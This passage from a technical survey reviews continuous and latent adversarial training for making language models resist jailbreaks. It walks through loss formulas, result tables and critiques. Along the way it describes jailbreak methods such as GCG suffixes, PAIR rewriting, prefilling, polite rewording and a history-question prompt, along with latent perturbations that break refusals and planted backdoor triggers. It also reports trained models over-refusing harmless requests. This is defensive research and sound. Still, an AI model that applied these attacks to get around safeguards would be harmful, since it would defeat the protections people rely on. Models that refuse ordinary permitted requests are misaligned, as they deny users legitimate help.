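The radius is a fraction of the average length of the model's token embeddings. The main text gives 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, 0.075 for Zephyr-7B, and 0.1 for the smaller Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini, although an appendix lists 0.3 for CAT on the last two. Jia and colleagues measured tokens in other models and found that nearly all were farther than this from their nearest neighbour, so the perturbations probably almost never turn one token into another.

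A training step works as follows:

1. Take a harmful request x, a harmful answer ŷ and a safe answer y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that."
2. Search the balls in ten gradient steps for the perturbation δ that makes ŷ most likely.
3. Take an ordinary request x′ with a good answer y′ from a set of everyday conversations.
4. Update the model to reduce the loss below, where p is the probability the model gives to an answer.

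−½ log p(y | x + δ) + ½ log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y′ | x′)

The loss has three terms. The toward loss makes the refusal more likely, the away loss makes the harmful answer less likely, and the utility loss keeps the model useful. The training data contain seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

The away loss can fall without limit, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound. In early runs it dominated training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a cutoff, usually −5, below which a further fall has almost no effect on training.

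The method also differs from adversarial training on images in that its search may miss the worst point for one term of the loss, the toward loss. The search looks for the δ that makes the harmful answer most likely, and the toward loss uses the same δ, even though another might make the refusal less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues considered running a second search for this term but left it to future work because of the extra computation.

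### CAPO, a variant without ordinary conversations

CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation) replaces the three losses with one. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original, whose probabilities are p₀:

h = log [ p(y | x + δ) / p₀(y | x) ] − log [ p(ŷ | x + δ) / p₀(ŷ | x) ]

Training minimises (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25 the target for h is 2, which means the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's should be e² (about 7.4) times its value in the original model. Overshooting the target raises the loss, which discourages the model from drifting towards refusing everything, so CAPO needs no ordinary conversations to train on. The frozen copy receives the request without the perturbation, because training became unstable when both models received the perturbed version.

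### What the ball saves in computation

Xhonneux and colleagues measured computation in forward and backward passes, the two basic computations in training a network. R2D2 uses 2,570 passes to find one adversarial example, while CAT and CAPO each use 20. Over a whole training run, R2D2 uses about 166 million passes and CAPO about 553,000. The paper's headline figure of 299 times less computation comes from these two totals. CAT uses 234,000 passes, about 708 times fewer than R2D2.

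A single gradient step may be enough. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with one-step CAPO, the success rate of an optimised text attack fell by 62.5 percentage points, against 52.5 points with ten steps. The perturbations were essential, however. The same fine-tuning without them lowered the attack's success rate by 2.5 points on Gemma and raised it by 2.5 points on Phi-3, a difference of one request in each case.

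### Results against text attacks

The main test used 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. GCG appends an optimised string of tokens to a request. AutoDAN evolves whole prompts, and in PAIR another language model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's answers. The in-context attack puts many examples of compliance before the request. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, and in the last column the share of 40 simple, harmless requests that each model answered:

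| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | In-context | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 85 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 0 | 65 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.5 | 90 |
| Gemma-2B, original | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 42 | 100 |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
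| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 0 | 100 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 100 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 99 |
| Zephyr, R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, original | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 97.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95 |

The original table labels the Zephyr CAT row as CAPO, but its figures match those that the text gives for CAT.

Training in balls that contain hardly any other words made all five models much more resistant to optimised text. The benefit was larger than Altinisik and colleagues found for film-review classifiers, where ball training did little against word swaps on average. But the two goals differ, because a chat model can become more robust simply by refusing more readily, whereas a review classifier must still tell good reviews from bad ones.

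Conversational attacks still worked on some models. PAIR succeeded on 31 of the 40 requests against Mistral after CAT, down from 36, and on 16 against Phi-3 both before and after. One possible reason is that GCG only adds text after the request, so the wording the model learned to refuse remains, whereas PAIR can replace all of it. That cannot be the whole explanation, because CAT cut PAIR's success on Zephyr from 87.5% to 10%, and CAPO stopped PAIR completely on Phi-3. A wider ball does not explain CAPO's advantage on Phi-3 either, because its radius, 0.05, was smaller than CAT's.

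If an attack fails on all of only 40 requests, its true success rate could still be about 7%, so the paper's "100% attack robustness" for Phi-3 with CAPO is less certain than it sounds. The in-context attack also succeeded against the same model on 7 of the 40 requests.

Xhonneux and colleagues also attacked Gemma and Phi-3 with no limit on how far the embeddings could move, and this broke all the trained versions. The training had made harmful answers harder to elicit near the original embeddings, but the models could still produce them.

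### The correlation of 0.99

The strongest evidence that robustness inside the balls predicts robustness to text is a correlation of r = 0.99 between models' losses under an embedding attack and their losses under GCG, which attacks through text. Xhonneux and colleagues trained several versions of Gemma with CAPO, attacked each version both ways, and measured its loss on the harmful answer. A high loss means that the attack failed to make that answer likely.

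The paper reports a p-value of 0.0075, which implies that the correlation is based on four versions of one model, probably trained at four radii between 0.0125 and 0.1. With four points, normally distributed data and no true relationship, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so p = 1 − |r|. An r of 0.9925, which rounds to 0.99, then gives exactly 0.0075. Three points would give a p-value above 0.06, and five would give about 0.001.

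One of those versions may account for much of the correlation, because with only four points, a single extreme one can bring r close to 1 almost regardless of the other three. This version, at one end of the range of radii, had a GCG loss of about 14.9 and scored zero on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing would score 25%. A model this damaged is unlikely to give a harmful answer under either attack, because it hardly gives useful answers. It isn't clear which radius produced it, because the main text associates larger radii with more robustness and less usefulness, while an appendix describes the reverse.

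Even at face value, the result covers only one base model, one training method and one text attack. It shows that settings which made embedding attacks harder also made GCG harder, which helps when choosing a radius. It doesn't show whether the model will refuse a request that someone has simply reworded.

Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues tested the relationship on a much larger scale in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025). They ran six text attacks on 33 open models with 300 harmful requests, trying 727 prompts per request and counting a success if any of them worked. The success rate of embedding attacks had a linear correlation of 0.87 with that of the six attacks combined, so continuous and text attacks are linked, though less closely than a correlation of 0.99 would indicate.

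However, Beyer and colleagues found that sending each model the harmful requests unchanged ranked the models better than embedding attacks did. Across model families, the rank correlation with the combined attacks was 0.94 for these plain requests and no more than 0.90 for embedding attacks. Embedding attacks ranked models better only with fewer than about 50 requests, because robust models comply with so few plain requests that a small sample often contains no successes, which makes the models impossible to tell apart.

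This makes it hard to attribute the prediction to the ball. The 33 models range from thoroughly to barely safety-trained, and a model with little safety training will do badly on every test. The paper also gives no radius for its embedding attacks, so the 0.87 figure applies to continuous attacks in general. It did compare the base Llama-3 model with checkpoints from CAPO training. The measures again agreed closely, but that comparison also included only four models.

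### Commands and polite requests

Xhonneux and colleagues found a counter-example while chatting with their own models and with the R2D2 model. The models refused requests phrased as commands but answered the same requests phrased politely, whether the requests were harmful or harmless. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and it did the same with a request for bomb-making instructions.

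They trace the problem to the training data. Collections of harmful requests, such as HarmBench, consist largely of commands that begin with phrases like "Tell me" or "Give instructions". A model can learn to refuse those requests by recognising their grammar instead of their meaning, which makes grammar a spurious feature, like the backgrounds in Moayeri and colleagues' experiments.

Many users phrase their requests politely, so this failure occurs on in-distribution inputs that were not seen in training. The extra words at the start of a polite request put it outside every ball around a command, so a more thorough search inside the balls would not reach it. Adding polite requests to the training set would address the cause.

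To measure the effect, Xhonneux and colleagues reworded HarmBench requests politely and called the result PoliteHarmBench. The table shows the percentage of these requests that led to a harmful answer:

| Model | Original | CAT | CAPO | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 5 | 0 | 10 | not tested |
| Phi-3-mini | 25 | 10 | 0 | not tested |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5 | 15 | not tested | not tested |
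| Zephyr-7B | 52.5 | 0 | not tested | 12.5 |

The overall results are less alarming than the anecdote. Only Gemma with CAPO did worse than its original model, and the automatic judge detected no harmful answers from three of the seven trained models. The judge missed some harmful answers, so the true rates are higher. The results also weakly support the claim that robustness to attacks carries over to natural wording, though the comparison covers only six models trained with CAT or CAPO. GCG worked most often on two of them, at 17.5%, and these gave harmful answers to 10% and 15% of the polite requests, while the other four ranged from 0% to 10%.

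The problem is easier to see with harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote requests for things like a cake recipe or the rules of football in the same commanding style as HarmBench. The R2D2 model refused more than half of them, and Phi-3 with CAT refused 14 of 40.

The usual tests of usefulness had not revealed this. Researchers often use the chat template, the standard formatting that marks a text as a turn in a conversation, when they test safety but not when they run MMLU. A model can therefore refuse nearly everything in conversation and still score well on knowledge. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked the models 5,700 MMLU questions with the template, the R2D2 model refused 308, Zephyr with CAT refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none.

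### A theory for linear transformers

None of these experiments explains why perturbing embeddings should help against text attacks. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) proved a result for a much simpler model, a linear transformer that learns from examples in its prompt.

Each prompt contains N examples followed by a new input. Each example pairs an input vector xᵢ with a number yᵢ = w·xᵢ. The weights w change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples to predict the number for the new input. A matrix W turns each input into an embedding, much as a language model looks up its token vectors. During training, an opponent moves the embedding of each example by up to ε in L2 distance. The test attack instead moves the last M inputs, before they become embeddings, by up to ρ each.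 Those last inputs stand in for the string that an attack like GCG adds to the end of a request.

Fu and Wang prove that the average error under this test attack is at most of the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

where the σ's are the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε makes the first term smaller. Fu and Wang conclude that training against perturbed embeddings provably improves robustness to perturbed inputs. The result does bridge two different spaces, and ρ can be larger than ε, so the theorem isn't limited to attacks that stay inside the training ball.

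The proof does not fully establish that conclusion, because a lower upper bound on the error does not mean that the error itself is lower. The singular values are those of the trained matrix, so they may also change with ε. The constant does not shrink, however large the radius becomes. The proof also replaces the true training loss with a simpler upper bound and assumes a particular initialization of the weights.

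The formula for the trained model's prediction shows one way in which a larger radius lowers the bound. If the inputs are single numbers with variance 1, W is a single number σ and the prompt is long, it reduces to

prediction = σ² / (σ² + ε²) × true value

With σ = 1, a radius of 1 halves the prediction, and a radius of 3 cuts it to a tenth. As the radius grows, the model approaches one that always predicts zero. No attack can change that model's output, but the model is useless, and its error is the constant that remains in the bound. A chat model that refuses everything would be robust in the same sense.

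The theory does not cover paraphrase. The test attack perturbs the last few inputs, each in its own position, and leaves the new input unchanged, so it cannot represent a rewording that adds or removes tokens.

### Regularising the embeddings

The bound is smallest when the singular values of W are neither very large nor very small. Fu and Wang turned this into a training method, ER-CAT, which adds a penalty to CAT's loss that grows with the spread of those values in the language model's embedding matrix. They compared it with CAT on six models, using 100 harmful requests and six attacks. The table shows the success rate of PAIR and a measure of usefulness, the percentage of everyday requests on which a judging model preferred the answer to that of an older reference model:

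| Model | PAIR: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Usefulness: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 64.4 | 7.8 | 16.0 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 24.2 | 13.4 | 4.6 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.8 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.2 | 15.2 | 13.6 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 21.0 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

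CAT did far better against PAIR on Mistral in Fu and Wang's tests than in the original paper, where PAIR still succeeded 77.5% of the time. Fu and Wang used a later version of Mistral and trained different parts of the network, and the model's usefulness fell from 91% to 16%. Much of the robustness may therefore come from the model no longer answering most prompts well. MMLU scores, which fell by only a few points in the original tests, do not measure this kind of damage.

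ER-CAT preserved much more usefulness than CAT on Vicuna and somewhat more on Mistral, but attacks on both models succeeded more often. On Llama-3.1 it made the model less useful and barely changed its resistance to PAIR. It is doubtful that the penalty explains the gains, because Fu and Wang also reduced the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 in CAT to 0.1 in ER-CAT. That change alone could make a model more useful and less robust. Varying the strength of the penalty between 0.2 and 1 had no consistent effect, which they attribute to the optimiser.

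### Giving hard examples more weight

CAT averages its adversarial loss over the harmful examples, so a few requests on which the model does badly can disappear among many easy ones. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, propose a method called WARDEN that gives the hard examples more weight. It leaves the search inside the balls as it is and replaces the average of the losses L₁, …, Lₙ with

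λr + (λ + κ) log [ (1/n) Σᵢ exp( Lᵢ / (λ + κ) ) ]

Here κ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, and training adjusts λ. Each example's weight is proportional to exp(Lᵢ/(λ + κ)). If three examples have losses of 1, 1 and 3, the third gets 38% of the weight when λ + κ is 10 and 79% when it is 1.

The number r is the radius of a different kind of ball, which contains every reweighting of the training set whose Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) from equal weights is at most r. Within this ball, examples can gain or lose weight but not move, whereas the Wasserstein ball that describes ordinary adversarial training lets them move a short way. Reweighting therefore cannot add a request that is absent from the training set.

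On 40 HarmBench requests, WARDEN lowered the average attack success rate from CAPO's 44.1% to 20.6% on Mistral and from 22.6% to 12.1% on Zephyr. However, the share of harmless requests that the Zephyr model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. The gains over CAT were smaller because attacks already succeeded less often against CAT models. On Llama-3, one version of WARDEN reduced attack success from 6.3% to zero, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 100% to 65%. The tests did not include PAIR or any other attack in which a second model rewrites the request. The paper warns that reweighting existing examples does not guarantee protection against substantially different attacks.

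The baseline results include plain harmful requests, which the original CAT paper did not report. Zhang and colleagues found that Mistral retrained with CAPO still complied with 67.5% of them, while GCG attacks succeeded 55% of the time. The original paper lists no CAPO settings for Mistral, so poor tuning may explain this, but testing with GCG alone would have made the model look safer than it was.

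The original Mistral complied with 80% of plain requests and the CAT-trained version with 2.5%. On PoliteHarmBench, where the requests are polite, the figures were 42.5% and 15%. The polite requests drew fewer harmful answers from the original model but more from the trained one, as one would expect if part of what it learned from CAT was to refuse commands. The comparison is rough because the two papers used separate training runs and possibly different requests, and 15% of 40 is only six answers. It needs repeating on a single model.

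## Latent adversarial training inside the network (LAT)

CAT perturbs a request before the network processes it. At that stage, a reworded request can lie far from the original even if both mean the same thing. Deeper in the network, where representations are more abstract, the two may be closer together. Latent adversarial training (LAT) therefore places the ball around a hidden layer's activations, in the hope that perturbations there can stand in for inputs nobody has found.

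### Searching activations instead of inputs

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges two 2019 posts on the idea: Paul Christiano's "Worst-case guarantees" and Evan Hubinger's "Relaxed adversarial training". Relaxing a search problem means enlarging the set of candidates to make the search easier. A search through activations can follow the gradient, as CAT's search through embeddings does.

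Trojans, also called backdoors, show why latent adversarial training might help. A trojan is a behaviour that someone plants in a model through its training data, and it appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to guess it, but perturbing the activations might produce the same behaviour without the trigger.

Let f be the part of the network up to the chosen layer and g the rest. For an L2 ball, LAT solves

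min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε of L( g( f(xᵢ) + δᵢ ), yᵢ ) ]

Ordinary adversarial training uses f(xᵢ + δᵢ) here instead of f(xᵢ) + δᵢ. LAT is meant to prepare the model for inputs that differ from the training data in unknown ways. It does not assume that a real attacker can change the network's internal activations.

Prompts of a given length can produce only finitely many latent states, but the ball contains infinitely many, so many states in the ball correspond to no real input. Casper and colleagues think the method is promising because training on these extra states may cover failures that developers have missed. But some of the training may also go to states that never occur. To limit this, the researchers clip each perturbed activation to the range of values seen in the current batch.

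The surplus also doesn't guarantee that the ball contains the states that matter. Each hidden layer of a language model has one activation vector per token, so perturbing these vectors cannot add tokens to the prompt, just as perturbing the input cannot. The perturbation might still imitate the effect of a longer prompt, because the vectors for later tokens already combine information from earlier ones.

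### Trojans and unfamiliar attacks on images

Casper and colleagues planted trojans in a model, then fine-tuned it on clean data with one of three methods: ordinary adversarial training, LAT, or random latent perturbations of the same size as LAT's. They repeated this with several radii and plotted performance on clean data against robustness, using the area under the curve of best trade-offs as the overall score.

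The image model was a ResNet-50 with eight trojans. Four had a 64-by-64-pixel patch as their trigger, and the other four had a feature that some photographs already contained. The researchers also tested the model on 18 attacks from Kaufmann and colleagues' suite that they had not used in training.

Every model on the best trade-off curves came from LAT. Its improvement in area was 68% larger than that of ordinary adversarial training for both the unfamiliar attacks and the patch trojans, but only 1.5% larger for the trojans with natural triggers, which are the closest of the three to what a camera would record. These figures compare two improvements, so they don't translate into percentage points of accuracy.

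Norm-bounded training at the input made most models less robust to the 18 attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues had found that such training helps against their attacks, but Casper and colleagues see no conflict, because some of their own runs improved too. They fine-tuned an already trained network for only one epoch (a single pass through the training images), which may explain part of the difference.

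### Smaller and mixed gains on text

For text classification, Casper and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a 24-layer language model, to recognise passages in which people get injured. They perturbed the third layer for LAT and the token embeddings for the comparison method. The test set included passages that people had written to fool such a classifier, which are closer to real use than optimised strings of tokens. LAT's improvement in area was 1.1% larger on these passages and 1.0% larger on trojans.

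For text generation, they trained Llama-2-7B-chat on a mixture of desirable and undesirable answers and planted eight nonsense sentences, each with a keyword as its trigger. Then they fine-tuned the model on desirable answers only, to see how much of the rest it would forget. They ran the experiment on two datasets with the same trojans:

| Dataset | Forgetting undesirable answers | Forgetting trojans |
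|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | no clear difference | LAT better |
| BeaverTails | LAT better | embedding perturbations better |

Latent, embedding-space and random perturbations each made the trojans more entrenched in some runs. Training a model to be stable around clean examples can therefore stabilise behaviour the trainer wants to remove. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, and found LAT less predictable and harder to set up than ordinary adversarial training.

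### Targeted LAT

In these experiments the search only raised the loss on the correct answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a specific target, a harmful answer ŷ that the model should never produce. With y as the refusal, the search looks for the δ that minimises

−log p(ŷ | x, δ) − log( 1 − p(y | x, δ) )

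and training then adjusts the weights to minimise the same expression with the two answers swapped:

−log p(y | x, δ) − log( 1 − p(ŷ | x, δ) )

plus a loss on ordinary conversations. CAT's search considers only the harmful answer, while this one also tries to make the refusal less likely. The second term of the training loss approaches zero as the harmful answer becomes improbable, so it needs no cutoff like the one in CAT.

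The researchers perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, each within its own L2 ball, and only at the positions of the prompt. They chose the radius by trying several values. For the test on jailbreaks they combined the latent perturbations with embedding perturbations like CAT's. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B in per cent. Prefilling starts the model's answer with words of agreement, and the many-shot attack combines GCG with a long list of examples of compliance:

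| Training | Plain requests | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | Many-shot | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.6 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 16.5 | 63.8 |
| Refusal training | 0.0 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 63.9 |
| With embedding and latent perturbations | 0.0 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 61.3 |

Refusal training without perturbations stopped plain requests and most GCG attacks, but PAIR, which rewrites the request, succeeded more often than before the training. With perturbations, PAIR's success rate fell to 3.3%. The table cannot show how much of this drop came from perturbing the hidden layers. On Llama-2, embedding perturbations alone had already reduced PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0%, so latent perturbations could lower it by at most three more points.

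The choice of automatic judge matters more than these differences. PAIR's success rate against the original Llama-3 was 54.0% under a second judge instead of 8.9%, although Sheshadri and colleagues report that the methods compared similarly under both judges.

They also tried to break the trained Llama-3 by hand. This was fairly difficult, but one prompt that worked was a school pupil's question about the history of Molotov cocktails that ended by asking how to make one. It was ordinary text that no program had optimised.

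### Unknown triggers and translated questions

The best evidence that latent perturbations can stand in for unknown inputs comes from backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues took five language models that gave harmful answers when a prompt contained a secret keyword. They trained the models either with direct preference optimisation alone, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, or with the same method plus targeted LAT. Neither kind of training used the keywords.

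A separate model scored the answers to prompts that did contain the keyword, with higher scores for safer answers. For one backdoor, the score was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after preference training alone and 2.7 with LAT. For another, the corresponding scores were −10.1, −4.3 and 2.5. Preference training alone made one of the five backdoors stronger, while LAT weakened all five. MMLU scores usually fell by less than one point.

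This is a clearer success than the earlier work on trojans, probably because the trainers had examples of harmful text and the search could push the model towards it. The earlier experiments used nonsense sentences, which gave an untargeted search no such target. In ordinary use, a developer often knows which answers are unacceptable but not which prompts will elicit them, and targeted LAT suits that situation. However, it may be easier to stop a planted keyword from triggering one behaviour than to deal with the many ways people word a request.

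Experiments on unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model, included a natural shift from English to Spanish. Sheshadri and colleagues used English text to train Llama-2 to forget the Harry Potter books, then tested it in Spanish. A familiarity score measured how much its answers revealed about the books. The score fell from 0.683 to 0.038 with ordinary unlearning and to 0.012 with LAT. When the prompt contained a summary of the series, the scores were 0.116 without LAT and 0.039 with it. Translation changes nearly all the tokens, so the unlearning transferred well beyond rewording, though most of this transfer occurred without LAT. MMLU accuracy was 45.6% without LAT and 43.9% with it.

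Unlearning did not remove the knowledge entirely, even with LAT. In a second set of experiments, the researchers made Zephyr-7B unlearn hazardous biology and hacking, then trained it repeatedly on two examples of the removed material. This restored 74.7% of the lost test performance on average without LAT and 59.9% with it.

### What a radius means in a hidden layer

Casper and colleagues write that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret and that they had no principled way of choosing it.

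One reason is that neurons, unlike pixels, don't share a scale. If one neuron's activation typically varies by 10 and another's by 0.1, a perturbation of length 1 is a tenth of the first neuron's usual variation but ten times the second's.

Activations also have no fixed units. Doubling a layer's activations and halving the weights applied to them leaves the network's output unchanged, but makes a ball of the same radius half as large relative to the activations. In principle, training could reduce the adversarial loss this way without making the model more robust to any real input.

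Researchers have tried to correct for scale, with little success so far. Casper and colleagues allowed larger perturbations to neurons that vary more and found no clear difference in results. Sheshadri and colleagues rescaled the activations so that they varied equally in all directions, searched for a perturbation within a ball in the rescaled space, and converted it back. When they trained a model to unlearn Harry Potter, this made the unlearning weaker but preserved more of the model's general ability. They also changed how they updated the weights, so the rescaling may not be the cause.

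In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) trained four models with LAT as a comparison for their own defence. They used a radius of 6.0 at four places, the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24. The safety score below is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers to requests disguised by twelve jailbreaks, six of which rewrite the request. The instruction score comes from IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions:

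| Model | Safety, original | Safety, LAT | Instructions, original | Instructions, LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 91.3 | 65.7 | 44.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 99.3 | 81.1 | 25.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 99.8 | 84.5 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 | 79.5 | 80.2 | 76.5 |

With the same radius, Qwen became moderately safer and lost little, while Llama became almost perfectly safe and largely stopped following instructions. Other differences between the models may contribute, but a radius that works for one model won't necessarily work for another. The objective Assogba and colleagues give has no term for ordinary conversations, which may explain some of the damage. MMLU scores again reflected little of it, falling 9.5 points for Llama and less than two for the others.

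### Random perturbations and safety behaviour

The work so far searched for the worst perturbation. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that random ones can be enough to weaken a model's refusals. They drew a random vector δ and gave it the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as the activation h that they wanted to disturb:

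δ′ = μ(h) + σ(h) · (δ − μ(δ)) / σ(δ)

They added such a vector at one layer before the model produced each new token, and repeated the test for every layer with 100 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests that led to a harmful answer, in per cent. "Any layer" counts a request if the perturbation worked in at least one layer, and "best layer" is the highest rate for a single layer:

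| Model | Random, any layer | Random, best layer | Gradient, any layer | Gradient, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 89 | 45 | 100 | 74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96 | 41 | 99 | 82 |

Both models had complied with very few of these requests before. The any-layer figures look worse partly because the attack gets 28 attempts at each request, one for each of Qwen's layers. The best-layer figures of 41% and 45% are fairer.

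Gu and colleagues' formula makes the perturbations large, although they describe them as minor. A vector of d numbers with mean μ and standard deviation σ has length √(d(μ² + σ²)), so δ′ is exactly as long as the activation h. If μ is close to zero, δ′ is also nearly perpendicular to h, and adding it turns the activation by about 45 degrees. CAT's perturbations, by comparison, are usually 5% to 10% as long as a token embedding. The result therefore shows that refusals often fail under heavy random disturbance. It doesn't show that a small nudge in any direction breaks them, or that any prompt could produce such a disturbance.

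The researchers built ASABench, a benchmark of 4,862 successful attacks on eight models that records the layer at which each attack worked. They used 60% of the cases for layer-wise adversarial patch training, a remedy that adds new random perturbations at the vulnerable layers and trains the model to give its original safe answer anyway. Despite its name, the method doesn't search for the worst perturbation. After 20 training steps, they averaged the new weights with the original ones to preserve general ability.

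On the remaining cases, the best-layer success rate fell from 60% to 28% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from 36% to 13% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and from 35% to 30% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by one to four points. The tests used the same kind of perturbations as training, so these gains are evidence of robustness to latent noise, not to new prompts. Casper and colleagues had earlier compared LAT with random latent perturbations, and LAT did better throughout on images.

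### From latent perturbations to unfamiliar suffixes

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, tested whether training on latent perturbations protects classifiers against added text. Their method, LAT-ReFT, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small correction to the activations of one layer. To save computation, it searches for perturbations in a copy of the network without a quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward blocks. The attacks appended either random tokens or a GCG string to IMDB film reviews. The table gives their success rates in per cent, with the random-token figure first:

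| Model | No defence | CAT | LAT | LAT-ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93 / 97 | 1 / 8 | 0 / 2 | 5 / 15 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 98 / 99 | 3 / 35 | 6 / 10 | 38 / 26 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 73 / 97 | 4 / 19 | 1 / 14 | 14 / 33 |

All the defences were trained on continuous perturbations but also protected against attacks that used actual tokens. LAT resisted GCG better than CAT on every model. The depth of the perturbation may not be the reason, because LAT also updated all the weights, whereas CAT updated less than 1% of them. LAT-ReFT was less robust than LAT but used 30% less computation per training step.

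The correction's effectiveness depends heavily on which tokens and layers it acts on. GCG succeeded against the Pythia model 61% of the time when LAT-ReFT corrected only the last token, compared with 26% when it corrected the last twenty. He et al. explain that the last token draws on earlier ones through attention, so an uncorrected perturbation in those earlier tokens still reaches the output. Corrections in late layers also worked poorly.

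On Qwen, random tokens defeated LAT-ReFT more often than GCG did. He et al. suggest that random suffixes cover a broader range of changes than the perturbations used in training and expose a bias towards one of the two labels. A developer who tested only GCG, the optimised attack, would have overestimated the model's robustness. Neither attack resembles anything a reviewer would write, and the main tests included no paraphrases.

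### Training on personality statements

Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, used training examples that differed much more from the test examples and included no harmful requests. They applied LAT to 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", and trained the model to disagree with each one while the search pushed it towards agreement.

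Their main model, Qwen3-8B, ended up with attack success rates at or near zero on HarmBench, both for plain requests and for five kinds of jailbreak. Mistral-7B, which has had less safety training, gives a more informative picture because some attacks still worked. TAP is another attack in which a language model rewrites the request. Success rates are in per cent:

| Mistral-7B | Plain requests | GCG | AutoDAN | AutoPrompt | PAIR | TAP |
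|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79 | 78 | 81 | 74 | 73 | 68 |
| After 8 training steps | 33 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 17 |

The optimised attacks almost stopped working, but a third of the plain requests still got a harmful answer, so a request was far less likely to succeed with a GCG string added than without one. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar weakness in Mistral after CAPO training. In both cases, resistance to optimised strings poorly predicted how the model handled ordinary wording.

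The balls around the personality statements contain no harmful requests, so the improvement must come from a broader change in the model. Greater reluctance to answer explains part of the improvement. On 1,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful, the original Qwen3-8B refused 53%, the model trained on personality statements refused 66%, and a version that Merzouk and colleagues trained with targeted LAT on harmful requests refused 99%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their Llama-3 model answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but they used a different model and a test without prompts written to sound harmful.

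Merzouk and colleagues also used a radius of 6, perturbing the embeddings and four hidden layers. Larger radii made attacks less successful, but a radius of 1 already gave most of the benefit. When they perturbed one place at a time, layers 8 to 16 worked best and the embeddings were much less effective, which supports moving the ball into the network.

In further experiments, the researchers reversed the desired answers, shuffled them, or used statements about unrelated traits, such as an interest in art. Each version could still lower the success rate of plain requests to 5%, but it damaged general ability much more. The relevant statements therefore seem to reduce the side effects, while much of the fall in harmful answers can come from latent adversarial training on almost any small set of statements.

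## Combining rewritten text with embedding perturbations (MixAT and SecPO)

CAT and LAT search for perturbations within a ball around each existing request. A reworded request usually lies outside that ball, so a trainer can reword the request first and then search around the new text. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) did this and stopped many attacks that still worked against CAT.

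### Moving the centre of the ball

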